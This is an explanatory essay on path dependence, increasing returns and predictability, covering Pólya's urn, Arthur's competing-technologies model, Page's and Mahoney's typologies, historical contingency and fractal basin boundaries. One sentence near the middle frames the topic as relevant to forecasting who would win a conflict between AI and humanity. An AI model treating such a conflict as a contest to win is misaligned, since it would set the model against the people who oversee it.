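# Path dependence and increasing returns: when small early events make final outcomes unpredictable

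## Predicting who wins without predicting how

A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on the events along the way and not only on its starting conditions and rules. For example, the rails on more than half of the world's railway routes are 4 feet 8½ inches apart. Engineering does not explain this width, since engineers have mostly preferred a broader one, as the economic historian Douglas Puffert points out. George Stephenson, the British engineer behind the earliest modern railways, had worked with it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle and kept it. Companies that built later lines copied it so that trains could run through onto the existing ones. If Stephenson had had a different early job, much of Europe and North America might have a different track width.

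Other processes end in the same place almost whatever happens on the way. A marble rolling around a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, whichever side it started from. If a contest between two technologies, companies or armies works like this, a forecaster only needs to know how strong the two sides are. But if it resembles the railway gauge, a forecaster can know all about both sides and still not know who will win.

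### The chess argument

An amateur playing Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, can be sure of losing but has no idea how it will happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, used this example in *Belief in Intelligence* to ask what it means to believe that Kasparov plays brilliantly. The belief doesn't help the amateur guess Kasparov's next move. If asked what Kasparov would play in some position, and then what a lesser grandmaster would play, the amateur would name the same move both times, whichever one looks best to an amateur. But the belief does let the amateur predict that the game will end in one of the possible positions that count as a win for Kasparov.

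The outcome is the final state one wants to predict, such as who wins, and the trajectory is the sequence of events that leads to it. Someone playing chess against Kasparov can predict that Kasparov will win, but not the moves that will lead to the win.

This may look like cheating, since a forecast that is vague about every step ought to be vague about the end. Yudkowsky answered that worry in *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay of 24 October 2008, with a thought experiment. Suppose the amateur writes down, for any position, how likely Kasparov is to make each legal move. A computer then plays chess by picking moves at random with exactly those probabilities. Move by move, the amateur is just as uncertain about the computer as about Kasparov. Yet the amateur will beat the computer easily and lose to Kasparov. When the computer makes a move that seemed unlikely, it has probably blundered.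 When Kasparov does, he has probably seen something. (A reasoner with unlimited computing power would not face this oddity, because it could assign a probability to every complete game, and the two opponents would then look quite different. Nobody can do that for chess.)

The prediction works because many paths lead to the same outcome. Kasparov chooses each move for its effect on the result, so if his opponent blocks one route to a win, he looks for another. Yudkowsky's other example is a ride to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can't predict whether the driver will turn left or right at the next junction. If the ride had begun in another district, the turns would have been different, but the car would still have reached the airport. To predict the destination, the passenger only needs to know that the driver wants to get there, drives well enough and knows the city.

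An outcome is convergent if most plausible sequences of events would have produced it, and contingent if small, plausible changes in early events would have altered it. A goal can make an outcome convergent, but an outcome can also be convergent without one. For example, when nobody is playing a pinball machine, gravity brings the ball to the hole at the bottom whichever path it takes.

The chess prediction also depends on the size of the gap in skill. Between two equally strong grandmasters, a single early slip may well settle the game, so whether the outcome is convergent or contingent can depend on the players, even under the same rules. The prediction also depends on chess being closed, with a complete list of legal moves, which few contests outside games have. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, observes that a novice facing a strong chess program cannot imagine everything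 it might do on the board, but does know that it will not tip the board over.

### Coins and urns

Averaging can make an outcome convergent even with no player involved. If you toss a fair coin 1,000 times, the share of heads will fall between 0.45 and 0.55 about 99.9% of the time, because the typical deviation from one half is 0.016. Even if the first ten tosses all come up heads, the expected share after 1,000 tosses rises only from 0.5 to 0.505.

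Suppose an urn holds one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back along with another of the same colour. The mathematician George Pólya devised this game to model, among other things, the spread of infectious disease. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the main result. With probability one, the share of red balls settles down to some fixed value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

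Four draws are enough to see where the second half of that comes from. The chance of drawing red, red, red, blue is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. The chance of blue, red, red, red is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is 1/20 again. The order never matters, only the number of each colour. Lopsided results can happen in fewer orders than even ones, but each of those orders is likelier, and the two effects cancel exactly:

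| Reds in four draws | Possible orders | Chance of each order (urn) | Total chance (urn) | Total chance (fair coin) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 | 4/16 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/30 | 1/5 | 6/16 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/20 | 1/5 | 4/16 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/5 | 1/5 | 1/16 |

Mailler (2023) gives the general calculation in *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn*. In n draws, any particular order with k reds has probability k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n−k)!) such orders, so every possible number of reds has the same chance, 1/(n+1). After 1,000 draws, the red share lies between 0.45 and 0.55 only about 10% of the time.

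The share settles because each new ball counts for less than the one before. The first draw moves the red share from one half to either one third or two thirds, while the thousandth cannot move it by as much as 0.001. Nothing pulls the share back towards the middle either. If 80% of the balls are red, the next ball is red with probability 0.8, and the expected share after that draw is still 80%. A streak of ten reds at the start is therefore close to decisive, although ten heads at the start would barely change a coin's long-run share of heads. The streak leaves 11 red balls and one blue, so the expected final share of red is 11/12, and blue ends up in the majority in only one run in 2,048. Such a streak occurs in one urn out of 11, compared with once in 1,024 for the coin.

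Mailler also describes a second way to get exactly the same statistics, which is to pick a number between 0 and 1 at random, make a coin that lands on red with that probability, and toss it to decide the colour of each new ball. Early accidents don't affect the outcome here, because the coin's bias fixes the eventual share before the first toss. Yet every sequence of colours has the same probability as in Pólya's urn, so nobody who watches a single run can tell which process produced it. Similarly, a technology that pulled ahead early and stayed ahead may have been better all along, or it may have been lucky, and the record of its rise can look the same in both cases. Reruns would distinguish the two processes, because another thousand tosses of the same coin would give nearly the same share as before, whereas a fresh urn with one ball of each colour could end up with any share.

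The final outcome can be predictable even when success breeds success. Pemantle discusses a variant of Pólya's urn, due to Bernard Friedman, in which every draw adds balls of both colours, for example 1,000 of the colour drawn and one of the other. The red share still converges to exactly one half with probability one, but extremely slowly. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, a single draw leaves one colour with 99.8% of the urn, and from then on, halving the expected imbalance takes roughly 10^150 times as many draws. Knowing the eventual share therefore doesn't help predict which colour will be ahead after a thousand draws.

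### Coarse and fine outcomes

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur (1983) imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. Nobody prefers left or right. Traffic is confused at first, but once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers choose it too, until everyone drives on that side.

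An option has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive or more effective as more people adopt it or as its lead grows, as driving on the left does on this island. Increasing returns are one case of positive feedback, which is any mechanism by which a change causes further change in the same direction. Pólya's urn also has positive feedback, but it is mild enough for both colours to survive. If a colour's weight in the draw grows more than proportionally with its number of balls, every new ball is eventually the same colour, as Sidorova (2018) explains in *Time-Dependent Balls and Bins Model with Positive Feedback*. Once everyone on the island keeps left, a small reward for driving on the right would tempt nobody. This is lock-in, the stage after which ordinary events no longer change which option wins. Some economists also use the word when an urn merely settles at a random value.

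Arthur suggests that a dog running into the road, or the placing of some traffic lights, might tip the island toward one side. He calls these small events, which he defines as events outside an observer's knowledge. An observer who knew about all of them could presumably predict the winning side. This kind of unpredictability therefore depends on what an observer can find out, and a better-informed observer may face less of it.

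Even an observer who knows nothing about dogs can safely predict that everyone will end up on the same side. Similarly, in Arthur's formal model of two competing technologies, one will take the whole market, but nobody can predict which. Whether an outcome is predictable thus depends on how specifically one describes it. This also applies to processes that look thoroughly predictable. The share of heads in 1,000 coin tosses will be close to one half, but the chance of exactly 500 heads is only about 2.5%. An amateur can predict that Kasparov will win a chess game, but not where the pieces will stand at the end.

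A fair number of disputes about historical accident seem to be disputes about how to describe the outcome. Arthur cites Friedrich Engels, who held in 1894 that if Napoleon had been missing, somebody else would have filled his place. Engels may be right, but his claim leaves open who that would have been, and a more cautious general might have changed much of what followed. Page (2005), in *An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence*, takes the westward expansion of the United States as a possible case of path dependence. Where people settled in 1852 depended on where others had moved in the previous three years, and it mattered whether farmers, ranchers or trappers came first. Still, California might well have become the most populous state even if nobody had found gold at Sutter's Mill. Page argues that events can depend on earlier events at every step even when the long-run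 result does not.

Any outcome becomes inevitable if it is described coarsely enough ("somebody will win") and accidental if it is described in enough detail. The description therefore has to be chosen before judging whether the outcome was predictable, so that nobody can pick one to suit their conclusion. It should also be one that somebody cares about. In a war or a race for a market, that is nearly always who wins, which Arthur's islanders could not have known in advance.

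When does a small early event decide who wins such a contest, and how large an advantage does one side need to win anyway? Some evidence comes from keyboard layouts, video formats, experiments that run the same market several times, races between countries for a new technology, the Second World War, and the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru. The answer matters for forecasting how the early development of artificial intelligence will turn out, and who would win if AI and humanity ever came into conflict.

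## How increasing returns let chance choose the winner

Alfred Marshall, the leading English economist of the late nineteenth century, showed that in an industry where every firm's costs fall as it grows, one firm ends up with the whole market. But he could say only that it would be "whichever firm first gets a good start". In a 1983 working paper on competing technologies, Arthur modeled how one competitor gets that start. He included the small events in the model and followed the market one buyer at a time.

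### Two technologies, two kinds of buyer

Suppose every firm in an industry uses the same outdated machine, and two new technologies, A and B, can replace it. Each firm keeps its old machine until it breaks down, then must immediately buy A or B. It chooses whichever is more profitable at that moment and never switches. Half the firms, called R-types, do work that suits A, and the other half, called S-types, do work that suits B. Both technologies improve with use, so each is more profitable for a new adopter if many firms have already adopted it.

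Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, gives some numbers adapted from Arthur's. Before anybody has adopted either technology, A would pay an R-type 10 and B would pay it 8. For an S-type it is the other way round. Every ten adoptions of a technology add 1 to what it pays the next adopter of either type. An S-type therefore buys B as long as the two are roughly level. But if A is 20 adopters ahead, its extra experience is worth 2 points, which cancels out the S-type's preference for B. (At a lead of exactly 20 the two pay the same. The calculations below assume that ties go to the leader.)

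| State of the race | R-types buy | S-types buy |
|---|---|---|
| A ahead by 20 or more | A | A |
| Neither ahead by 20 | A | B |
| B ahead by 20 or more | B | B |

The old machines break down in no particular order, so the next buyer is equally likely to be an R-type or an S-type. While neither technology is 20 ahead, A's lead goes up by one when an R-type arrives and down by one when an S-type does. This is a random walk, like the winnings of a gambler who bets a dollar on each toss of a fair coin.

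Sooner or later the lead reaches 20 in one direction or the other. If A is ahead, the next S-type buys A too. From then on, every newcomer buys A whatever its own preference, so the lead can only grow. This threshold is called an absorbing barrier, and reaching it is lock-in. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix, identifies the first S-type who buys A as the sign of lock-in.

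With diminishing returns, the same firms would share the market. Hydroelectric power works like this, because builders use the best dam sites first and later dams cost more. If every ten adoptions took 1 point off a technology's payoff, R-types would stop buying A once it was 20 ahead, and both types would then buy whichever technology was behind. The barriers would be reflecting, pushing the lead back towards zero. After 10,000 adoptions, A's share would be within about 0.1 percentage points of 50%.

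With constant returns, adoptions don't affect payoffs, so R-types always buy A, S-types always buy B, and there are no barriers. A's share behaves like the share of heads in a long series of coin tosses. After 10,000 adoptions, it is typically half a percentage point from 50%.

### The odds of winning

Let U be the lead at which A takes the market, and D the lead at which B does. While the race lasts, each arrival is as likely to raise A's lead as to lower it, so the expected lead stays at zero, including at the moment when the race ends. If A wins with probability P, the race ends with A ahead by U with probability P, and behind by D with probability 1 − P. Therefore:

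P × U − (1 − P) × D = 0, which gives P = D/(U + D).

With both barriers at 20, each technology wins half the time. Now give A an intrinsic advantage of 1 point, so that it pays every adopter 1 more than before. R-types now prefer A by 3 points and stay with it until B is 30 ahead. S-types prefer B by only 1 point and give up on it when A is 10 ahead. With U = 10 and D = 30, A wins 75% of the time. B still wins one race in four, although A has become better for everyone. (With an advantage of more than 2 points, A would win for certain, because even S-types would want it from the start.)

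In a random walk, the square of the lead grows by 1 per step on average, so the average number of adoptions before lock-in equals the average squared lead at lock-in. Here that is 0.75 × 10² + 0.25 × 30² = 300, which is also U × D. With both barriers at 20, it is 400.

At any point in the race, if A is x adopters ahead, it wins with probability (D + x)/(U + D). In both examples, each adopter added to A's lead raises that probability by 2.5 percentage points. So even when nobody can predict the winner at the start, it becomes easier to predict as the race goes on.

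Suppose the first machine to break down belongs to an R-type instead of an S-type, and all the later arrivals stay the same. A's lead is then higher by 2, which raises its chance of winning by 5 percentage points. Changing the first buyer therefore changes the winner in one history out of 20. That is a lot of influence for one buyer among several hundred, but the winner depends far more on the combined effect of all the early accidents than on any one of them.

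### Unpredictable to whom?

The observer in Arthur's model knows the return each technology gives each type of firm at every stage, and she knows that the two types are equally common. The only thing she doesn't know is when the old machines will break down. If she knew that, she could work out the order in which the firms would buy and predict which technology would win.

The dates are the small events here, and the winner is unpredictable only in a model that leaves them out. Arthur's argument doesn't require them to be truly random, and he thinks even dice are predictable to someone with complete knowledge of the world. He compares this to weather forecasting, where unobserved eddies can grow into large errors unless the observing stations are closer together than the smallest eddy.

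Let z(n) be A's market share after n adoptions. Arthur calls the outcome predictable if the observer can write down in advance forecasts f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on such that, with probability one, the gap between f(n) and z(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. With constant or diminishing returns, she can forecast one half every time. With increasing returns, the share goes either to 0 or to 1, and no forecasts written in advance can approach both. Knowing that A has a 75% chance of winning doesn't help her meet this definition, because the share never settles at 0.75.

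He defines three more properties in the same spirit:

- An outcome is ergodic if different sequences of small events lead, with probability one, to the same market shares in the long run.
- It is flexible if an arbitrarily small change in payoffs, made at any stage, can still affect how many people choose each technology later.
- It is efficient if, at every stage, none of the options that people adopted pays either type less than the options they passed over.

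| | Constant returns | Diminishing returns | Increasing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barriers | none | reflecting | absorbing |
| A's long-run share | one half | one half | 0 or 1 |
| Predictable | yes | yes | no |
| Ergodic | yes | yes | no |
| Always flexible | no | yes | no |
| Always efficient | yes | yes | no |

Constant returns fail the flexibility test because an R-type that prefers A by 2 points won't switch to B for a tiny subsidy, whether it is offered at the start or later.

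Under increasing returns, the effect of a subsidy depends on its timing. If a government pays 1 point to every buyer of A from the start, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%, as in the calculation above. Once B is 30 ahead, the same subsidy achieves nothing, and the amount needed to win back a buyer rises with every further sale of B. Arthur advises a government with a clear favourite to support it at the outset, but he concedes that governments may find it hard to tell which technology will turn out better.

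A market can settle on the worse technology without any chance being involved. Puffert reproduces an example of Arthur's in which all adopters are alike. Technology A gives each adopter 10 plus 0.1 for each earlier adopter, and technology B gives 4 plus 0.3 for each earlier adopter. The first buyer takes A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. If the first 100 buyers had all chosen B, they would have received a total of 1,885 instead of 1,495. Anyone who knew the payoffs could have predicted that A would win, so an inferior technology's success doesn't show that the outcome was unpredictable.

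Arthur also warns historians against looking only for reasons why the winning technology was superior, because under increasing returns its adoption may have made it superior. His example is the petrol car, which seems to have pulled ahead of the steam car in America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol designs were temporarily better. He suggests that steam might have been preferable if engineers had developed it as far, but the support for this is thin. It comes from 1970s engineering estimates of what a modern steam car could do.

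### A disputed reception

Arthur wrote the paper at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. In *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, Arthur (1994) recalls sending it to the *American Economic Review*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review* again under new editors, and finally the *Economic Journal*, which published it in 1989 after a second appeal. According to IIASA, he rewrote it 14 times.

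Arthur partly blames his decision to keep the mathematics simple. Referees could not admire the paper's technique, and it did not solve a problem that economists already recognised. But he also describes hostility to the subject. At a lunch in Berkeley in March 1987, one economist told him that increasing returns did not exist. Another added that even if increasing returns did exist, economists could not allow them, because every small industry would then ask for a subsidy.

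The economist Paul Krugman, whose early work was on increasing returns in international trade, dismissed this history as "pure fiction". In his January 1998 article *The Legend of Arthur*, he counted about 140 papers on increasing returns in mainstream journals by 1987. He also thought Arthur's models were basically similar to ones the game theorist Thomas Schelling had developed in the 1970s. Krugman's companion piece, *An Increasing Returns Chronology*, lists a 1981 paper in which Michael Spence showed how falling costs let a few firms dominate high-technology industries.

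Krugman is right that increasing returns were a respectable subject by then. The first footnote of Arthur's own working paper refers to a "vigorous literature" and cites both Krugman and Spence. But it describes that literature as concerned with statics, meaning which end states are possible. Arthur added a way to follow a market to one of those end states and to calculate the odds of each. Kenneth Arrow, a Nobel laureate in economics, singled out the same features in his foreword to Arthur's 1994 book, *Increasing Returns and Path Dependence in the Economy*, praising the models for being dynamic and for showing how random deviations affect long-run tendencies.

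Arthur's paper has become one of the most cited in economics. In a later assessment, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In*, Page reports over 13,000 citations. In Page's view, Arthur qualified the prevailing belief that markets choose the best technology, arguing that whether they do depends on how a technology's payoff changes as more people adopt it.

### Where increasing returns come from

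Arthur's R-types and S-types benefit from learning by using. As people use a technology, they discover its faults, and engineers build what they learn into the next version. Supersonic aircraft, for example, improved rapidly once real designs had flown.

Network effects make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. A fax machine is useless to someone who owns the only one. Network effects also helped Stephenson's track gauge spread.

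Scale economies lower the cost of each unit as volume rises. In Arthur's freight example, if a new industrial region happens to send its goods by rail, the railways can spread their costs over more traffic and charge less, which draws more customers away from the roads. In another country, a small event might favour the roads, and the two countries could end up with different transport systems.

Expectations matter most for standards, because someone who buys into a standard cares about what other people will choose later. If buyers expect standard A to win, they buy A, and A wins, even if they had little reason to expect it. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, Arthur (1989) found that rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse, because buyers who can see which technology is likely to win have a reason to adopt it before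 its lead alone would persuade them.

### When the feedback runs out

To keep his model simple, Arthur assumed that nobody owns either technology and that buyers cannot wait. Without an owner, nobody can cut a technology's price or advertise it, which might be enough to decide which one wins. Liebowitz and Margolis point out in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that much depends on buyers being unable to wait. If later adopters always do better than earlier ones, everyone would rather go last, and it is unclear why anybody would go first. In Arthur's model, the first firms adopt because their machines have broken down.

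Other simplifications matter less. Arthur expected similar results with more than two technologies. If every buyer had slightly different tastes, the hard barriers would be replaced by a gradual shift, with more buyers switching to the leader as its lead grew.

Lock-in depends heavily on the assumption that payoffs keep rising without limit. Arthur notes that if learning runs out and payoffs level off, the situation comes to resemble constant returns, and both technologies can survive. Suppose that in the example with both barriers at 20, each technology stops improving after 50 adoptions. A can then lock in only if it gets 20 ahead before B has more than 30 adopters, and the same holds for B. Lock-in happens in only about 5% of races. In the other 95%, neither technology keeps a large enough lead in experience to win over the other's buyers, so R-types keep buying A, S-types keep buying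 B, and the market splits evenly.

Increasing returns are therefore not enough for early accidents to determine the winner, a point Page (2006) makes more generally in *Path Dependence*. The feedback has to keep growing until the leader's advantage outweighs people's reasons for preferring its rival. In cotton spinning, those reasons were strong. The ring spinning machine was more efficient, but the mule could handle a wider range of cotton grades. Manufacturers had access to different grades, and the two machines shared the market until the 1920s.

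Arthur also thought that the most common kind of lock-in in practice did not need random arrivals. People adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time. By the time conditions change, users and their equipment have adapted to it, and a better alternative cannot get started. His examples are the programming language FORTRAN, from the 1950s, and the American colour television system. In the model, this is a long run of R-types followed by only S-types. If the first 20 buyers are all R-types, A keeps the market permanently, however many S-types follow.

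## Kinds of path dependence, and which of them defeat prediction

The winner of Arthur's race between two technologies is both path dependent and unpredictable, but many path-dependent processes are easy to forecast. Scholars in several fields have sorted path dependence into kinds, usually to study something other than predictability, such as whether markets produce inefficient outcomes.

### Degrees of regret

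Liebowitz and Margolis start from any action that affects which choices are available later. They then distinguish three degrees of path dependence, according to whether the action did harm and whether anyone could have avoided it:

- **First degree:** no alternative would have been better. Someone who parts their hair on the left on a whim may do so for life and lose nothing by it.
- **Second degree:** an alternative would have been better, but nobody could have known that at the time.
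- **Third degree:** a better alternative was feasible and people had the information to recognise it, but they took the worse path anyway.

The same outcome can be an example of any of the three degrees of path dependence, depending on the facts. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine three versions of VHS's victory over Beta, a rival video format. If the formats were equally good, the path dependence was first degree. If Beta later improved in ways that nobody foresaw, it was second degree. If most buyers already preferred Beta but didn't know that others did too, it was third degree.

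They argue that only the third degree conflicts with the standard economic view that outcomes are efficient "and therefore predictable". But efficiency is only one basis for a forecast. In every degree, the winner may be predictable or unpredictable:

| Degree | Predictable winner | Unpredictable winner |
|---|---|---|
| First | A factory keeps the power system that it rightly judged best | Islanders settle on left or right, which are equally good |
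| Second | Everyone buys what looks best, and it later disappoints | Chance picks between two options that look equal, and the winner later disappoints |
| Third | Arthur's identical buyers all take A, though B would have paid them more in total | B beats A by luck, though everyone knows that A would pay more on average |

Liebowitz and Margolis concede the top right-hand case, since a theory of efficiency cannot predict which of several equally efficient options will win. In second-degree path dependence, a forecaster who shares the buyers' mistaken beliefs may predict their choice perfectly but not foresee their regret. The legal scholar Mark Roe proposed a similar scale of weak, semi-strong and strong path dependence, which Liebowitz and Margolis summarise in a 1998 encyclopedia entry. Roe's scale also measures how bad the chosen path is, so it doesn't help a forecaster either.

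### The next step and the long run

Page distinguishes two ways a process can depend on its past. It has outcome dependence if the result of a single period depends on earlier results, and equilibrium dependence if the long-run distribution of results depends on them. (Page uses "outcome" to mean the result of one period, not the final state.) Equilibrium dependence implies outcome dependence, but not vice versa.

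Pólya's urn has both, but Page's Balancing Process has only the first. The balancing urn also starts with one maroon ball and one brown ball, but whoever draws a ball puts it back with a ball of the opposite colour. Each draw therefore changes the odds of the next one, yet the maroon share always ends up at one half. Suppose that 80 of the 100 balls in an urn are maroon. After 100 more draws, the expected maroon share is still 80% under Pólya's rule but about 57% under the balancing rule, and after 900 draws the balancing rule brings it down to 50.3%.

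Page borrows an example from early Stuart England, where eligible men took turns in elected office. Who held a seat depended on who had held it before, but over time each man held it about equally often.

It is a theorem that a random process has only one long-run distribution, whatever happened early on, if it has a finite number of possible states, its rules never change, and it can get from any state to any other, however improbable the route. Anyone who claims that an early accident changed the long run therefore has to say which condition fails. In Arthur's race the last condition fails, because once A is 20 adopters ahead there is no way back.

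The theorem doesn't guarantee that forecasters can predict who or what will prevail at a given date. In Page's model of an unstable government, two parties compete, and whichever holds power keeps it for another term with probability 2/3. The model is not path dependent in the long run, because each party governs half the time regardless of which one started. But if you know who governs today, your best guess about who will govern five terms from now will be right only 50.2% of the time, and guesses about later terms will be even closer to chance.

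Page also shows that increasing returns and equilibrium dependence can each occur without the other. In one of his urns, drawing a maroon ball adds one ball of each colour, which raises maroon's share because maroon is in the minority. Drawing a brown ball adds a batch of brown balls, and the batches get bigger over time. Both colours have increasing returns, but brown always takes over. Page suspects that the petrol car won in this way. Electric cars outsold it at first, but people could carry petrol to a farm in a can, and most Americans lived in the countryside. He thinks petrol would win nearly every time if history were rerun, whereas Arthur suspected that early accidents had mattered. Neither view can be tested by rerunning history, but Page's argument identifies an advantage that did not depend on which car was ahead.

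Path dependence can occur without increasing returns, as an urn with four colours shows. Drawing a red ball adds a maroon one, and drawing a maroon ball adds a red one. Green and brown are paired in the same way. Each draw makes the colour just drawn less likely, so no colour has increasing returns. But if you count red and maroon as one colour and green and brown as another, the process is Pólya's urn, in which each combined colour can settle at any share.

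### Does the order matter?

In Pólya's urn, the chance of drawing maroon depends only on how many balls of each colour have already been drawn. Page calls this "phat" dependence, an anagram of "path", and reserves "path dependence" for processes in which the order can matter too. For example, a juror's vote is phat dependent if it depends only on how many earlier jurors voted guilty, and path dependent if it also depends on who spoke first.

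In the urn that Page uses to show strong dependence on order, the first draw adds one ball of the colour drawn, the second adds two, the third adds four, and so on. Suppose the first three draws are two maroons and a brown:

| Order of draws | Maroon share afterwards, Pólya's urn | Maroon share afterwards, doubling urn |
|---|---|---|
| Maroon, maroon, brown | 3/5 | 4/9 |
| Brown, maroon, maroon | 3/5 | 7/9 |

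The doubling urn eventually settles on one colour, so Page's statement that it never settles down appears to be a mistake. After k draws in a row of one colour, the other colour has less than 1/2^k of the balls, so a run becomes harder to break the longer it lasts. Every draw has at least a 29% chance of starting a run that never ends, so such a run eventually starts and its colour takes over. Maroon's expected share stays the same from one draw to the next, so its chance of taking over equals its current share, which is 44% after one order of draws and 78% after the other.

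A forecaster facing the doubling urn needs the full sequence of past draws, while for Pólya's urn she needs only the number of draws of each color. This difference does not determine whether she can predict the final result in advance. Before the first draw, she cannot predict the result of either urn. Order also matters in the urn where brown always takes over, yet she can predict the winner from the start.

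### Chains of events

Sociologists and historians mostly study single sequences of events, which they cannot describe with an urn model. Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, distinguishes two kinds of sequence. In a self-reinforcing sequence, an institution forms and then keeps reproducing itself. In a reactive sequence, each event is a response to the one before it, and the last may look nothing like the first.

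In *Path dependency and contingency*, the philosopher Daniel Little (2012) discusses Mahoney's account and adds an example that fits the self-reinforcing kind. The American interstate highway programme favoured cars over trains in the 1950s, which now makes it hard to build a passenger railway that covers its costs. Page retells the political scientist Jacob Hacker's account of American health insurance, which began more like a reactive sequence. Wage controls in the Second World War stopped firms from attracting workers with higher pay, so some offered health benefits instead. The sequence had become self-reinforcing by the time unions and workers came to expect these benefits and more employers provided them.

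Long reactive sequences are hard to predict because a little uncertainty at each step compounds. If a chain has ten links and each follows from the last with probability 0.9, the whole chain has a 35% chance of happening. With 0.99 per link, the chance is 90%. The final outcome may be more likely than any one chain, because other chains may also lead to it.

Mahoney calls a sequence path dependent only if it is highly sensitive to early events, prior conditions cannot explain those events, and what follows is relatively deterministic. On this definition, every path-dependent sequence is unpredictable at first and fairly predictable later. A historian has to show that the early events were accidents before using the label, and so can't use the label as evidence that they were.

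### What philosophers mean by contingency

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould imagined "replaying the tape" of life from the Cambrian period, more than 500 million years ago. He asked whether *Pikaia*, a possible ancestor of all vertebrates, would survive again, or whether one of the stranger animals that lived alongside it would survive instead. In *Replaying Life's Tape*, Beatty (2006) found two different ideas in Gould's answer.

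Beatty distinguishes two notions of historical contingency. Unpredictability means that the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, while causal dependence means that different starting points lead to different outcomes. For example, whales and fish both lack legs, but whales still have small remnants of a pelvis because their ancestors walked on four legs. Beatty also describes a combined notion, common in the philosophy of history, in which the earlier state was necessary but not sufficient for the outcome.

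Only unpredictability is a problem for a forecaster who knows the starting point. Causal dependence helps her, because it makes the past informative. For example, a biologist who knows that whales had four-legged ancestors has a reason to look for a pelvis. A marble in a bowl lacks this dependence. It settles at the bottom wherever it starts, so knowing its starting point doesn't help predict where it will end up.

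Beatty discusses a natural experiment that the biologist Jonathan Losos and colleagues studied in *Anolis* lizards. No species lives on more than one of the islands of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico. But each island has a short-legged type that creeps along twigs, a longer-legged type that runs on trunks and the ground, and two other types suited to other parts of trees. A forecaster could have predicted these types fairly well from the trees, but could hardly have predicted the particular species.

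In *Historical contingency*, the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem (1997) treats contingency as a matter of degree. The more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is. Contingency in this sense differs from chance, because an outcome can have causes that fully determine it and still be highly contingent if slightly different causes would have produced something else. In *If counterfactuals were excluded from historical reasoning*, Ben-Menahem (2016) adds that claims about what would have happened depend on how one describes the events, but that evidence can still support or undermine these claims.

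Her measure is close to what "contingent" means for a forecaster, but it doesn't account for how precisely the forecaster can observe the process. If moving a ball by a millimetre would have changed where it ended up, the result is contingent by her measure, but someone who can measure the ball's position to a thousandth of a millimetre may still predict it.

### Chaos, boundaries and shocks

Three things can make an outcome hard to predict: several possible end states, sensitivity to initial conditions, and later shocks. People often confuse them, particularly when comparing path dependence to chaos.

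Suppose a rule repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943, and never settles. The rule has no randomness, but a small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step. An error of one part in a billion makes the forecast useless after about 30 steps, and each extra decimal place of accuracy extends the forecast by only three or four steps.

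Yet for almost every starting value, x spends exactly one third of its time below 0.25 in the long run, and its average is 0.5. Chaos makes the trajectory unpredictable, but the long-run averages are still predictable. Liebowitz and Margolis note that economists borrowed the idea of sensitivity from chaos theory but applied it to a different kind of system, one that settles into one of a few stable states.

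A system with several possible end states can still be predictable. Rain that falls on a mountain range may flow down either side, but a forecaster who knows roughly where a drop landed can nearly always tell which. She will be unsure only about drops that landed close to the ridge. The starting points that lead to a given end state form its basin of attraction. When the boundary between two basins is a smooth line, like the ridge, measuring starting points ten times more accurately reduces the number of uncertain cases to a tenth.

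Grebogi, McDonald and colleagues (1983) showed that many systems are much less cooperative. Their boundaries can be fractal, with strips of one basin running between strips of the other at every scale. If ε is the measurement error, the share of starting points whose end state remains uncertain shrinks in proportion to

ε^α,

where α is called the uncertainty exponent. A smooth boundary has α = 1. If α is 0.1, a tenfold improvement in measurement removes only about a fifth of the uncertain cases, because 10^0.1 is about 1.26. To remove nine tenths of them, the error has to shrink by a factor of 10^(1/0.1), or ten billion, as *Exploring Geometrical Properties of Chaotic Systems* (2024) points out.

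Lamb and Le (2025), in *Final state sensitivity and fractal basin boundaries from coupled Chialvo neurons*, estimated the exponent α for a simple mathematical model of two connected nerve cells. Each cell behaves regularly on its own, but the connected pair ends up firing either periodically or chaotically, depending on where it starts. When they made the error 256 times smaller, the share of uncertain starting points fell only from 84% to 37%. They estimated α at 0.18, so cutting the uncertain share to a tenth would require measuring the starting point several hundred thousand times more precisely. With other settings of the model, they found exponents from almost 0 to 0.56.

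The exponent can also be exactly zero. Better measurement then doesn't improve prediction at all, as *Periodic-orbit analysis and scaling laws of intermingled basins of attraction* (2009) explains for a model of an ecosystem.

With a low exponent, the uncertain share of starting points shrinks slowly as measurement improves, but that share may be small to begin with. If only one starting point in a thousand is uncertain, a forecaster can do very well without better measurements. The exponent is also hard to apply to history. McDonald, Grebogi and colleagues (1985) argued that fractal boundaries should be common in typical dynamical systems, but estimating an exponent means repeatedly starting a system from almost identical points, which is easy with equations but impossible with a war.

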